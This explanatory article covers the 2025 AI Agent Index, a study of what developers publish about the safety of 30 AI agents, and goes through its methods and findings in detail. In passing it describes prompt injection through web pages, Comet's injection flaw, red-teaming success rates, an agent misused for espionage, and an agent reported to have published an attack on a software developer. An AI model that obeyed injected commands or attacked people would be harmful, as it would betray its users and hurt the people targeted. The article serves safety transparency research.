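# The 2025 AI Agent Index and the lack of published safety information about AI agents

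## What did the Cambridge-led study report?

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed what developers tell the public about 30 widely used AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a user's files, with limited human involvement. The survey found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. The team posted the paper online on 19 February 2026, and Cambridge's announcement and the first press reports followed the next day. The peer-reviewed version appeared on 25 June 2026 at FAccT, an annual academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held that week in Montreal.

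The paper has nine authors from eight institutions. Leon Staufer, who led the work, was then studying for an MPhil at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The co-authors came from the University of Washington, Harvard Law School, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Concordia AI, an organisation in China. Many outlets took it for an MIT study, probably because two of the nine are at MIT, which also hosts the Index's website. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* credits MIT's computer science laboratory, heise online's *AI agents* refers to "the MIT scientists", and Robotics & Automation News (2026) describes the Index as "compiled by MIT researchers".

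Three figures carried the news. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026):

- 4 of the 30 agents have a system card of their own, meaning a published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of that particular agent;
- for 25 of the 30, the developer discloses no results from internal safety tests;
- for 23 of the 30, there is no public information about testing by outsiders.

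The 2025 AI Agent Index was revised on 6 May 2026, which changed some other counts but not these three. They cover only what companies published, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private is among the 25, as is a company that did no testing. The Cambridge announcement describes developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices. This goes slightly further than the data, because the researchers' failure to find public information does not show whether developers had any evidence to withhold.

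In an interview that Free Malaysia Today carried on 20 February, Staufer called for more openness and for evaluations "unique to the actual context" in which people use an agent. Staufer said that the past year's releases could work on a task for longer without a human stepping in, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems". Staufer conceded that context-specific evaluations are very hard to do and that nobody outside the very big AI companies currently does them. As an example of what can go wrong, Staufer cited the software developer Scott Shambaugh, who had reported a few days earlier that an agent had published an attack on him.

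### From a chatbot to an agent

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, applies the word "agent" to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). That definition would include a thermostat. The Index uses a narrower one, which requires a system to show, to a significant degree, all of four features that earlier writers had stressed. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists them as autonomy (the system works with minimal human oversight), goal complexity (it pursues a high-level objective by planning and setting subgoals), environmental interaction (it acts on the world directly, through tools) and generality (it copes with vague instructions and new tasks).

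To see how an agent differs from a chatbot, suppose someone types, "Book me a train from Cambridge to York on Friday morning for less than £60."

A chatbot passes the sentence to a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as those in the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The model generates a text reply, which may include the usual route, a ticket site and a note that fares tend to rise close to departure. The chatbot does nothing further, and the user opens the site, picks a train and pays.

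An agent can run on exactly the same model, and the model still does nothing except produce text. What differs is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. Engineers also call this the harness. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. With a scaffold in place, the booking runs as a loop:

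1. The scaffold assembles the model's input. This contains the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and anything stored from earlier sessions, such as the user's railcard.
2. The model answers with a proposed action in a format that the scaffold can read, for instance a command to open a ticket site.
3. The scaffold checks the proposal against its permissions and, if they allow it, carries it out with a tool, in this case a browser.
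4. The ticket page loads, and the scaffold adds its contents to the model's input as text or as a screenshot.
5. The model proposes the next action, such as typing "York" into the destination box, and the loop repeats. It ends when the model produces a closing message in place of an action, or pauses when the scaffold needs the user's consent, for example before payment.

A mistake by the chatbot is a wrong sentence, which the user may notice before acting on it, but the agent can pay for the wrong ticket before the user has a chance to catch the mistake. The model's input now also includes text written by strangers, because at step 4 the words on the web page arrive in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. An attacker can hide a command in the page in the hope that the agent will obey it, a technique known as prompt injection.

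An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. In *Trustworthy agents*, published in April 2026, Claude's developer Anthropic distinguishes the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. It warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, a tool with too much freedom or an exposed environment. The data an agent can reach and the stakes also differ between a laptop inside a company network and somebody's phone. In practice, Staufer's request for tests that fit the context of use therefore means that an agent tested on the phone would also need testing on the laptop.

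### Three kinds of agent

On the AI Agent Index site the team sorts its 30 products, which come from 22 companies, into three kinds.

Twelve of the 30 agents are chat agents, which take instructions in a conversation and can use tools. They include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the general-purpose assistant Manus. They also include Anthropic's Claude Code, although its conversation takes place in a programmer's terminal, where it can edit files and run commands.

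The 2025 AI Agent Index covers five browser agents, which operate a screen much as a person would, by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, for example, are web browsers with an agent built in. Someone booking the train to York would most likely use this kind of agent.

Most of the 13 enterprise agents are platforms for building agents. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze Agents let a business assemble its own agent, usually from templates or on a visual canvas, connect it to customer records or email, and choose which events trigger it. The finished agent therefore has at least two makers, the company that sells the platform and the customer that configures it. Often a third company supplies the underlying model, because almost all the agents in the Index from outside China depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini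 models. HubSpot's agents, for example, run on OpenAI models.

### Five levels of autonomy

The Index grades each product's autonomy on a scale that Kevin Feng, an author of both papers, developed with two colleagues at the University of Washington. The scale defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and each level is named for the user's remaining role. To illustrate the levels, the three researchers imagined asking one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, five times to help its user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

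| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and offers to complete lines of code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. |
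| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which areas to explore more deeply. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take control. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources and datasets alone. It turns to the user only for a password or access key, or to confirm the format of the report. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch. |

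Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at L1 and OpenAI's Operator at L2. A train-booking agent that interrupts its user only to confirm the payment would be at L4.

The names are easy to confuse with those of an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. The older labels describe the AI rather than the user, so "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3, the reverse of their order in the table. Like the Index, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, adopts Feng's scale. It requires stricter controls at each higher level. It also compares such scales to the levels of driving automation, which regulators and car makers already use as a common reference.

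Feng and colleagues, whose scale the Index uses, argue that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can be at L1 or L2 if its developer makes it ask before every step, and a weak one can be near the top. Their example of a weak but highly autonomous agent has only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. If they are right, a company cannot excuse a high level of autonomy as the inevitable result of a better model. The test they propose for assigning levels separates autonomy from capability less clearly. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if it passes. If it fails, a helper gives it increasing assistance until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that is bad at the tasks would therefore be rated less autonomous, whatever its developer intended. The Index's researchers did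 not run this test, but assigned levels based on public documents and what they could see in the products' interfaces.

The Index places chat agents mostly at L1 to L3, since they carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents work at L4 or L5 and leave the user little chance to intervene midway. A person configures an enterprise agent at L1 or L2, but once deployed it often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed database entry. Many single products also span several levels. The Index rates Claude Code L1 to L4 because it behaves like a simple chatbot in planning mode but can take many steps without asking when automatic approval is on.

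### What a system card is

Large AI companies usually publish a system card when they release a new foundation model. The University of Cambridge describes agent-specific system cards as formal safety and evaluation documents, covering topics from an agent's autonomy and behaviour to analyses of real-world risk. The 2025 AI Agent Index found such cards for only four agents, from three companies: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

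Many other agents run on a model that has a card, but the 2025 AI Agent Index does not count this in the agent's favour. The reason follows from the loop described above. A model's card may contain good evidence on how often the model refuses to help with fraud, but a buyer of the train-booking agent would still not know whether the agent pays twice when the page reloads, or whether it obeys a sentence planted among the ticket prices. Those outcomes depend on the browser tool, the stored payment details and the point at which the scaffold asks for consent. Staufer complained in the announcement that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with the underlying language model and publish little or nothing about the agent built on it.

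### Agents since the survey

The Index describes its 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and they are not the best agents of today. Of the 30, 24 had been released, or had received a major update to their agent features, in 2024 or 2025. Within weeks of the cutoff, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread widely and drew serious security concerns, too late for inclusion, as Gizmodo noted at the time. Early in 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* quoted that international report's finding that the periods over which agents can work alone "are lengthening rapidly". Anthropic remarked in April that a single new generation of models can noticeably shift what agents can do. By July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed the increasing deployment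 and capabilities of autonomous agents among the main developments of the past year. A product keeps its name when its developer puts a newer model inside, so an entry for Claude or ChatGPT in the Index describes the 2025 product.

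## How did the researchers choose and document the agents?

### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

*Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the Index, describes how the researchers used language models to help draw up a list of candidates. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in a mode that does long web searches, to name the most significant agents on the market, specifying that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". They also gave ChatGPT the list so far and asked whether any important agents were missing. The searches produced 95 candidates. The team compared these with the 2024 edition of the Index, a Princeton project that collects agents' test results, and an online directory of more than 600 agents. Two experts on Chinese AI advised on products that the searches might have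 missed.

The 2024 edition covered 67 agents. For 2025 the researchers wanted fewer agents and more detail about each, so they screened candidates against three sets of criteria. An agent had to meet all the criteria for agency and practicality, and at least one for impact, as of 31 December 2025. When the researchers were unsure whether an agent qualified, they documented it first and then decided whether to keep it.

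The agency criteria turn the four features in the Index's definition of an agent into working tests:

- Autonomy: the agent reaches at least L2.
- Goal complexity: the agent accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: the agent chooses its own tools and has write access to a computer, which means that it can change things (save a file, submit a form) as well as read them.
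- Generality: the team set no numerical threshold for this criterion.

A tool call is one pass through the loop described earlier. The train-booking agent would make three by opening the ticket site, typing "York" and pressing the search button, so the requirement is easy to meet. A chatbot that looks up a timetable and summarises it would fail a different requirement, because it has no write access.

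An agent could show its impact in any of three ways. One was public interest, for which the team required at least 10,000 Google searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with a star. Another was a developer worth at least $1 billion. An agent also qualified if its developer was on one of four lists:

- the companies in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models;
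- the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body;
- the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024;
- the signatories of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a Chinese counterpart from the same year.

The researchers measured search volume using estimates from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, for the five most popular search terms for each product. GPT-5.2 proposed the terms, with instructions to avoid ambiguous ones because several agents share a name with something else. For Perplexity's product, "comet browser" was acceptable but "comet" alone was not, since people also search for astronomical comets. Claude Code would have qualified by any route, with 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 GitHub stars, and a developer, Anthropic, that was valued at $183 billion and appeared on three of the four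 lists.

The valuation and the lists both concern the company rather than the product. An agent from a billion-dollar company can be in the Index even if few people use it, as long as it meets the other criteria.

The practicality criteria require a product that is open to the public, works off the shelf without software engineering skills, and can do general-purpose tasks in practice, however its developer advertises it. Together with the impact criteria, they leave out several kinds of agent:

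- Internal agents. The Index does not cover agents that a company uses only in-house, or products in limited preview. Staufer and colleagues remark that the agents deployed inside the leading AI companies are much more opaque than those they studied.
- Toolkits for programmers. This is probably why OpenAI's Agent SDK was a candidate but did not make the final list, while the company's visual Agent Builder did.
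- Specialised agents. The researchers left out GitHub Copilot because it only does coding. Harvey, a legal product, was also a candidate and is also absent. Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent too, but the team admitted it because it can do general tasks by writing and running code.
- Small developers' agents, unless they attract enough searches or stars.

Some companies sell both ready-made agents and a tool for building them. If the two served similar purposes, the researchers combined them in a single entry and described the most capable agent a customer could get from either. They gave products for different audiences separate entries, so OpenAI has five of the 30 entries and Google has three.

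### Filling in 1,350 fields

The 2025 AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 for all 30. Four fields hold the data on impact: search volume, GitHub stars, the developer's valuation and its presence on the lists. The other 41 fall into six categories.

| Category | Number of fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Product overview | 8 | Release date, price, advertised uses |
| Company and accountability | 8 | Legal entity, terms of service, company-wide safety framework |
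| Technical capabilities and system architecture | 8 | Underlying model, tools, memory |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level, actions that need approval, ways to stop the agent |
| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Whether the agent identifies itself to people and to websites |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | Sandboxing, safety tests, known incidents |

According to the AI Agent Index site, only nine of these 41 fields are the same as in 2024. Sixteen are new, and the team made the other 16 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. For most fields, readers therefore cannot directly compare the 2025 and 2024 entries to see whether disclosure has improved.

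Seven of the nine authors filled in the fields. Each was responsible for the same fields for every agent, so that one person's idea of what counts as sandboxing, for instance, would apply to all of them. They worked from developers' documentation, blogs, help pages, legal terms, research papers and conference videos, and they archived every web page they linked to.

The annotators also opened accounts and looked at the products where they could. For example, the annotator who rated the Comet browser was unsure whether to choose L4 or L5 because they had never seen it ask for approval. But the team ran no experiments. They did not attack any agent, run benchmarks or check how an agent presents itself to websites, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code. If a developer wrote that its agent asks before making a purchase, the researchers recorded the claim without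 testing it.

Staufer and colleagues gave the annotators two rules that matter especially for the safety fields. Tests of the foundation model count only if the developer puts them properly in context. When customers build their own agents on a platform, the entry describes the most capable agent a customer could readily set up and notes the default settings.

At least one other annotator reviewed each field. Discrepancies came up in 37 of the 1,350 fields, just under 3%, and the team resolved them by discussion. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors they had missed. The model received the existing annotation for one field of one agent at a time and searched the web for primary sources. A second call to the model turned the results into a suggested annotation with links, a confidence rating and a list of differences from the human version. An annotator compared the two versions,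 checked the sources and decided whether to change anything.

On 12 December 2025, the researchers emailed every company in the Index a link to the draft annotations and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. They promised to keep the correspondence confidential and explained what "None found" meant. The Index's website still has a form for corrections.

### What an empty field means

"None found" means that the researchers found no public information about an item. They wrote "None" only when they had confirmed that the item was absent. "Not applicable" means that the question does not arise. For example, the Claude Code entry has this label in the parent company field because Anthropic has no parent company.

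The AI Agent Index distinguishes between "None" and "None found", and its entry on Opera Neon, a browser agent from the Norwegian company Opera, uses both. The researchers marked interoperability as "None" because, according to them, Neon supports none of the shared standards by which agents connect to tools or to one another. They marked web conduct, which covers matters such as whether an agent respects a website's request to keep bots out, as "None found" because they found no statement on whether Neon respects such requests.

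The annotators instead wrote "unsure" when information might exist somewhere. A few published fields contain this entry, including the one for the model Comet runs on.

### The eight safety fields

The category on safety, evaluation and impact is the source of the figures that the press reported. Its eight fields are:

- Guardrails: measures that prevent harmful actions, such as a filter for hidden instructions or a request for confirmation before a payment. For a building platform, the field also covers guardrails that the customer can add.
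- Sandboxing: whether the agent runs in a closed environment, for example on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and what it can reach from there.
- Risks evaluated: the dangers for which the developer tested, such as prompt injection or help with making biological weapons.
- Internal safety evaluations: the developer's own tests, their results, and whether they covered the agent or only the model.
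- Third-party testing: tests by outsiders, including red-teaming, in which experts attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. General audits of a company's compliance with standards do not count.
- Benchmarks: scores on standard tests, as the developer reported them.
- Bug bounties: programmes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. A published channel for such reports also counts.
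- Known incidents: safety incidents in 2025 and vulnerabilities that somebody has reported.

The University of Cambridge calls all eight fields "safety-related", but they differ greatly. The benchmarks field is mostly about capability. A developer can fill it by publishing how well its agent operates a screen or writes code, which helps a buyer judge whether the agent can book a train ticket but not whether it will leak their card number. The incidents field covers things that have gone wrong, so it can be filled even if the developer publishes nothing.

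### Comet beside Claude Code

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and advertises it for "everything that can be delegated", including email, groceries and holiday plans. The table shows the AI Agent Index's entries for *Comet* and *Claude Code* side by side.

| Safety field | Comet | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Defences against prompt injection | Training to refuse malicious instructions, filters for untrusted content, user approval for editing files and running commands |
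| Sandboxing | None found | Optional isolation of files and network; the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders |
| Risks evaluated | Prompt injection through web pages | Section on misuse of agents in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Internal safety evaluations | None found | The same section |
| Third-party testing | None found | Section of the same card on a red-teaming benchmark |
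| Benchmarks | None found | Reference to the same card |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents | Prompt injection flaw; hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer | Cyber-espionage campaign |
| Fields with information | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Comet's four filled fields contain little evidence about how safe it is. Perplexity describes defences against prompt injection and says it tests for this risk, but the researchers found no test results, so readers can't tell how often attacks succeed. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that Perplexity has published research on prompt injection, but they found no account of how the company evaluated Comet itself.

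The information in Comet's "known incidents" field came from outside the company. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet was open to prompt injection through web pages. The hidden interface could also run commands on the computer's operating system, outside the browser. If nobody had reported these problems, Comet would have three filled fields instead of four and would look less transparent.

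Claude Code's eight are more substantial, but four of them refer to a single document, the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can run on. Under the researchers' rule, a model's card would not normally count. But this one has a chapter on agent safety, and its table of contents lists a section of about a page on malicious use of Claude Code, as well as tests of prompt injection in coding. Since the entry links to no separate card for Claude Code, these parts are presumably why the Index lists the agent as having its own system card.

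The entry for third-party testing cites a section of the same card on a benchmark named after Gray Swan, an AI security company. The reader again depends on Anthropic's account of the results. In the Claude Code incident, attackers used the agent for espionage, whereas the reports on Comet concern flaws that could expose its users.

The entry doesn't include the results. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts. In a test of computer use, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. A company deciding whether to let an agent read email from strangers would want to know which of these figures applies to its case. A count of filled fields doesn't distinguish between these results, or between them and a failure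 rate of 100%.

The count is the number of topics on which the researchers found public information. It helps readers see which topics a developer hasn't addressed publicly. For example, someone choosing between Comet and Claude Code can see that only Claude Code's developer has published anything on sandboxing, and can ask Perplexity, Comet's developer, about it. The count can mislead if it is used to rank agents by safety, or even by openness.

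OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has seven filled fields, one fewer than Claude Code, but its evidence is more specific to the agent. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry draws on a system card written for that product. It lists the tests OpenAI used for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a system out of its safety rules), false statements, bias, prompt injection, cyberattacks and autonomy, although some of the datasets are private. An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested the agent for biological risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. The only field without information is known incidents, because the researchers found none to report.

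Opera Neon and Comet each have four filled fields, but not the same four. Neon's entry has information on sandboxing but none on the risks that Opera evaluated. The sandboxing field counts as filled even though the sandboxing covers only part of Neon. Neon Make, a feature for work "beyond the browser", runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, while Neon Do, which acts on web pages, runs locally in the user's browser. Booking the train to York would use Neon Do, so it would happen outside the virtual machine.

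A filled field can also contain very little information, as two fields do in the AI Agent Index's entry for IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for building business agents. The guardrails field consists of one sentence, in which IBM says the platform automatically enforces "predefined guardrails and policies" and thereby prevents problems such as prompt injection. In the bug bounty field, the annotators linked to the page where anyone can report a security flaw in any IBM product, and noted that it was not specific to watsonx Orchestrate.

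## What safety information is missing?

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. These gaps include 135 of the 240 safety fields (eight for each of the 30 agents), or 56%, and 92 of the other 1,110 fields, or about 8%.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of fields, because many of the 1,110 record things that a company can hardly avoid publishing, such as the product's name, website and advertised uses. The 56% is therefore a better guide to safety disclosure than the comparison with 8%. Outside the safety category, gaps are most common in the fields on ecosystem interaction.

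A field can be empty because a company had nothing to disclose. The researchers found known incidents for eight agents. The incidents field is empty for the other 22, perhaps because nothing went wrong. Excluding that field hardly changes the result, since about 113 of the remaining 210 safety fields (54%) are empty.

### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty | Average filled fields per agent (out of 8) |
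|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% | 2.7 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 4.5 |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% | 3.5 |

The first press reports ranked browser agents as the worst, at 64%, because they used figures that the researchers later revised. The order of the top two categories means little because there are only five browser agents, so each accounts for a fifth of the fields in its category.

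The number of filled fields does not support the University of Cambridge's announcement, which described Comet as one of the "least transparent" browser agents. Comet has four, slightly more than the average for all 30 agents. Opera Neon also has four, and the other three browser agents (Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas) have eight between them. A better argument against Comet is that it works at L4 to L5 and the researchers found no safety test results for it.

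Enterprise agents have a low average, probably because the companies that sell them treat safety mainly as data security and compliance with standards, and leave many of the safeguards to their customers.

### What developers publish about each item

The researchers also counted how many of the 30 agents have public information on particular items.

| Item | Agents with public information |
|---|---|
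| Guardrails | 21 |
| Bug bounty or channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Known incidents | 8 |
| Third-party testing | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |

A system card is not one of the eight safety fields, and the researchers give no total for the field on risks evaluated. Some of their counts are probably stricter than a count of filled fields. For example, if a developer mentioned an internal test but gave no results, the field would be filled, but the agent would still be among the 25 without results. If the counts were not stricter, only two of the 30 agents would lack information on the risks evaluated, which is hard to believe.

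Developers are more willing to describe their safeguards than to publish evidence of how well those safeguards work. At least 16 agents have documented guardrails but no public results from internal safety tests.

Guardrails vary by product type. Eight consumer agents have limits on what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. In the train-booking example, a limit might stop the agent from opening the user's online bank. Companies that sell platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. If a travel company built a booking agent on one of these platforms, a traveller could read which guardrails were available but would not know whether the company had switched them on.

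Sandboxing is documented mainly for coding tools and browser agents. For seven of the 13 enterprise agents, the researchers found information about options for setting up guardrails but none about sandboxing or other containment.

For 18 agents, the company has a bug bounty or similar channel for reports from outsiders. Having such a channel, like IBM's general reporting page, does not show that anyone has looked for flaws in the agent.

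The eight agents with known incidents are Claude Code, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Comet and ServiceNow's AI Agents. They include two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat agents and three of the 13 enterprise agents. Staufer and colleagues write that documented incidents "concentrate in browser agents", but the difference is small.

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information on third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents. Of the other seven, it names only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as having documented tests. It does not explain why it omits Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, whose entries both mention third-party testing.

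Seven agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. On a stricter count, fewer than four agents would have a card of their own. In its case study of ChatGPT Agent, the 2025 AI Agent Index describes that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the only two systems with a "dedicated" card, and Claude Code's evidence is part of a model's card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also not listed under that name among the 30 entries, where Google's three are Gemini, Gemini CLI (a tool for the programmer's terminal) and Gemini Enterprise.

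### The most autonomous agents

On the AI Agent Index site, the researchers report that 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy" and that developers disclose agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 13. These are the same four that have their own system cards. The researchers do not name the other nine or give the threshold for "frontier".

Disclosure matters more for these agents because their users have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Someone deciding whether to use one has to rely on tests done beforehand, but for nine of the 13 there are no published tests of the agent.

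In the Index, agent-specific system cards are more common among agents with high levels of autonomy. Four of these 13 agents (31%) have one, and none of the other 17 do. This is probably because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the most autonomous agents and already publish system cards for their models.

### The charge of "safety-washing"

Nine of the 30 agents have published capability benchmark scores, but Staufer and colleagues found that these nine often lack published safety evaluations. They argue that this gap suggests a weaker form of "safety washing" (by analogy with "greenwashing"), in which developers publish general safety and ethics frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence outsiders would need to assess the risks.

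A safety framework is a company's overall plan for managing the risks of its AI. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The 2025 AI Agent Index found references to such frameworks for 15 of the 30 agents. Another ten have no framework documentation, and the remaining five presumably have something less specific. A framework may commit a company to testing its products before release, but customers still need the results.

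The 2025 AI Agent Index found that 15 agents are covered by a safety framework, but only five have public results from internal safety tests. The gap between capability and safety evidence is smaller, with nine agents having published capability benchmark scores. The Index found no such scores for the other 21, so many developers publish little evidence of any kind about how their agents perform.

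It is harder to show that developers are being selective, because the Index cannot establish whether they have unpublished safety evidence. A developer might run a capability benchmark because a ready-made one exists, but skip safety tests because, as Staufer conceded, tests that fit the context of use are very hard to do. It would then have no results to hide, but its users would be no safer. The researchers may have chosen the word "weaker" for this reason. They do not accuse any company of making false safety claims.

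### Differences between developers and countries

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported on safety most consistently and extensively, according to Staufer and colleagues. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Kimi OK Computer, a chat agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have the least, with one filled field each. Manus is listed among the agents with known incidents, so that must be its one field, and the researchers found no public information on its guardrails, sandboxing or safety tests.

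Even among the large companies, disclosure varies from product to product. Of its five entries in the Index, OpenAI has published agent-specific cards for two, ChatGPT Agent and Codex. The researchers list no such card for ChatGPT Atlas, which they rate at L2 to L4. Microsoft is one of the four companies with the most extensive reporting, but its Copilot Studio has no agent-specific card either. Buyers would benefit from checking what a company has published about the particular agent.

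Five agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index come from companies incorporated in China: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Only Z.ai has a published safety framework or documents its compliance with recognised standards. Among the 21 agents from American companies, 76% have some framework documentation and 95% have documented compliance. Of the four agents from Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands, three have framework documentation and all four have documented compliance. A chart in the Index puts the Chinese share for frameworks at 40%, or two of five, but one of five fits better with the total of ten agents that have no framework documentation.

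The researchers caution that Chinese companies may follow such standards without documenting it publicly. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage of safety frameworks, including those published only in Mandarin, so a language barrier is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of standards may explain some of it. SOC 2, one of the most common standards, comes from an American accountants' institute, and companies that sell mainly in China have less reason to pay for a SOC 2 audit. Some Chinese developers have also published research papers on how well their agents operate a computer, which fits the wider pattern of developers being more open about capabilities than about safety. However, the sample includes only five Chinese agents, so one new framework would double the share that have one.

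### Compliance documents in place of safety tests

The 2025 AI Agent Index found documented compliance with outside standards for 25 of the 30 agents, many more than had published safety tests. HubSpot, an American company that makes software for keeping customer records, is a typical example of how enterprise vendors use documented compliance.

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* describes 14 agents, including a Customer Agent that resolves support requests and a Prospecting Agent that researches potential buyers and carries out personalised outreach. The researchers give an L5 rating to Breeze agents that start automatically.

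One of HubSpot's main compliance documents is a SOC 2 report. According to the University of Virginia's information security office, such a report covers a service provider's controls over the security, availability, processing integrity and confidentiality or privacy of customer data. An independent accounting firm examines the controls and writes the report. The arc42 software reference page *SOC 2* explains that the audit does not lead to a certificate, unlike an audit for ISO 27001, the other standard that often appears in the Index.

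ISO 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to identify and handle risks to its information. IEC (2022), one of the two standards bodies behind it, describes the requirements as generic and applicable to organisations of any type or size, so they are not specific to AI companies.

These audits are useful for a product that handles customer records. An auditor might check, for example, that employees lose access when they leave and that the company logs who opens the database. But suppose a sales agent reads a potential buyer's website before writing to them, and the page contains a hidden command to include another customer's details in the message. The agent has permission to read those details, so it could send them even if every control in the audit worked. To find out how often this happens,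 someone has to attack the agent repeatedly and count how many attacks succeed.

HubSpot's *Trust Center*, where the company posts its security documents, includes a SOC 2 Type II report, which assesses how well controls worked over the year to 30 April 2025. HubSpot states that the report covers Breeze. It also states, in *Security, privacy, and control for teams that need enterprise confidence*, that its AI features run on the same infrastructure and controls as the rest of its platform. This is a good reason to count the audit as evidence about how Breeze stores data and who can access it. The audit is weaker evidence about what an agent will do with data it is allowed to use.

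HubSpot also had its software tested by an outside security company, PacketLabs, according to Staufer and colleagues. They criticise HubSpot for providing no methodology or results from this penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. However, in autumn 2025 HubSpot announced a report on an outside penetration test of its web application, including the language models behind its AI features. HubSpot says the report gives the test's scope, methods and key findings, as well as information on fixes.

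The two accounts may be compatible, because some of HubSpot's documents are not public. HubSpot's customers must confirm their email address to see restricted material such as the SOC 2 report, and anyone else must accept a confidentiality agreement. A business considering Breeze may therefore be able to read evidence that does not count as public in the Index. The business's own customers, who may receive messages from the agent, are less likely to see it. Even so, HubSpot's announcement mentions tests of the application and the models, but not of agents using their tools and permissions.

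For each of the 14 agents, HubSpot also provides a diagram of how data flows through the model and a list of security controls. It matches the controls to guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation. The page has no test results to show whether the controls work.

Staufer and colleagues see one safety advantage in Breeze's design. Its agents mostly work with internal databases and customer records, which creates a "natural sandbox" that limits their effect on the outside world. This protection is incomplete because the Customer Agent and the Prospecting Agent communicate with people outside the business.

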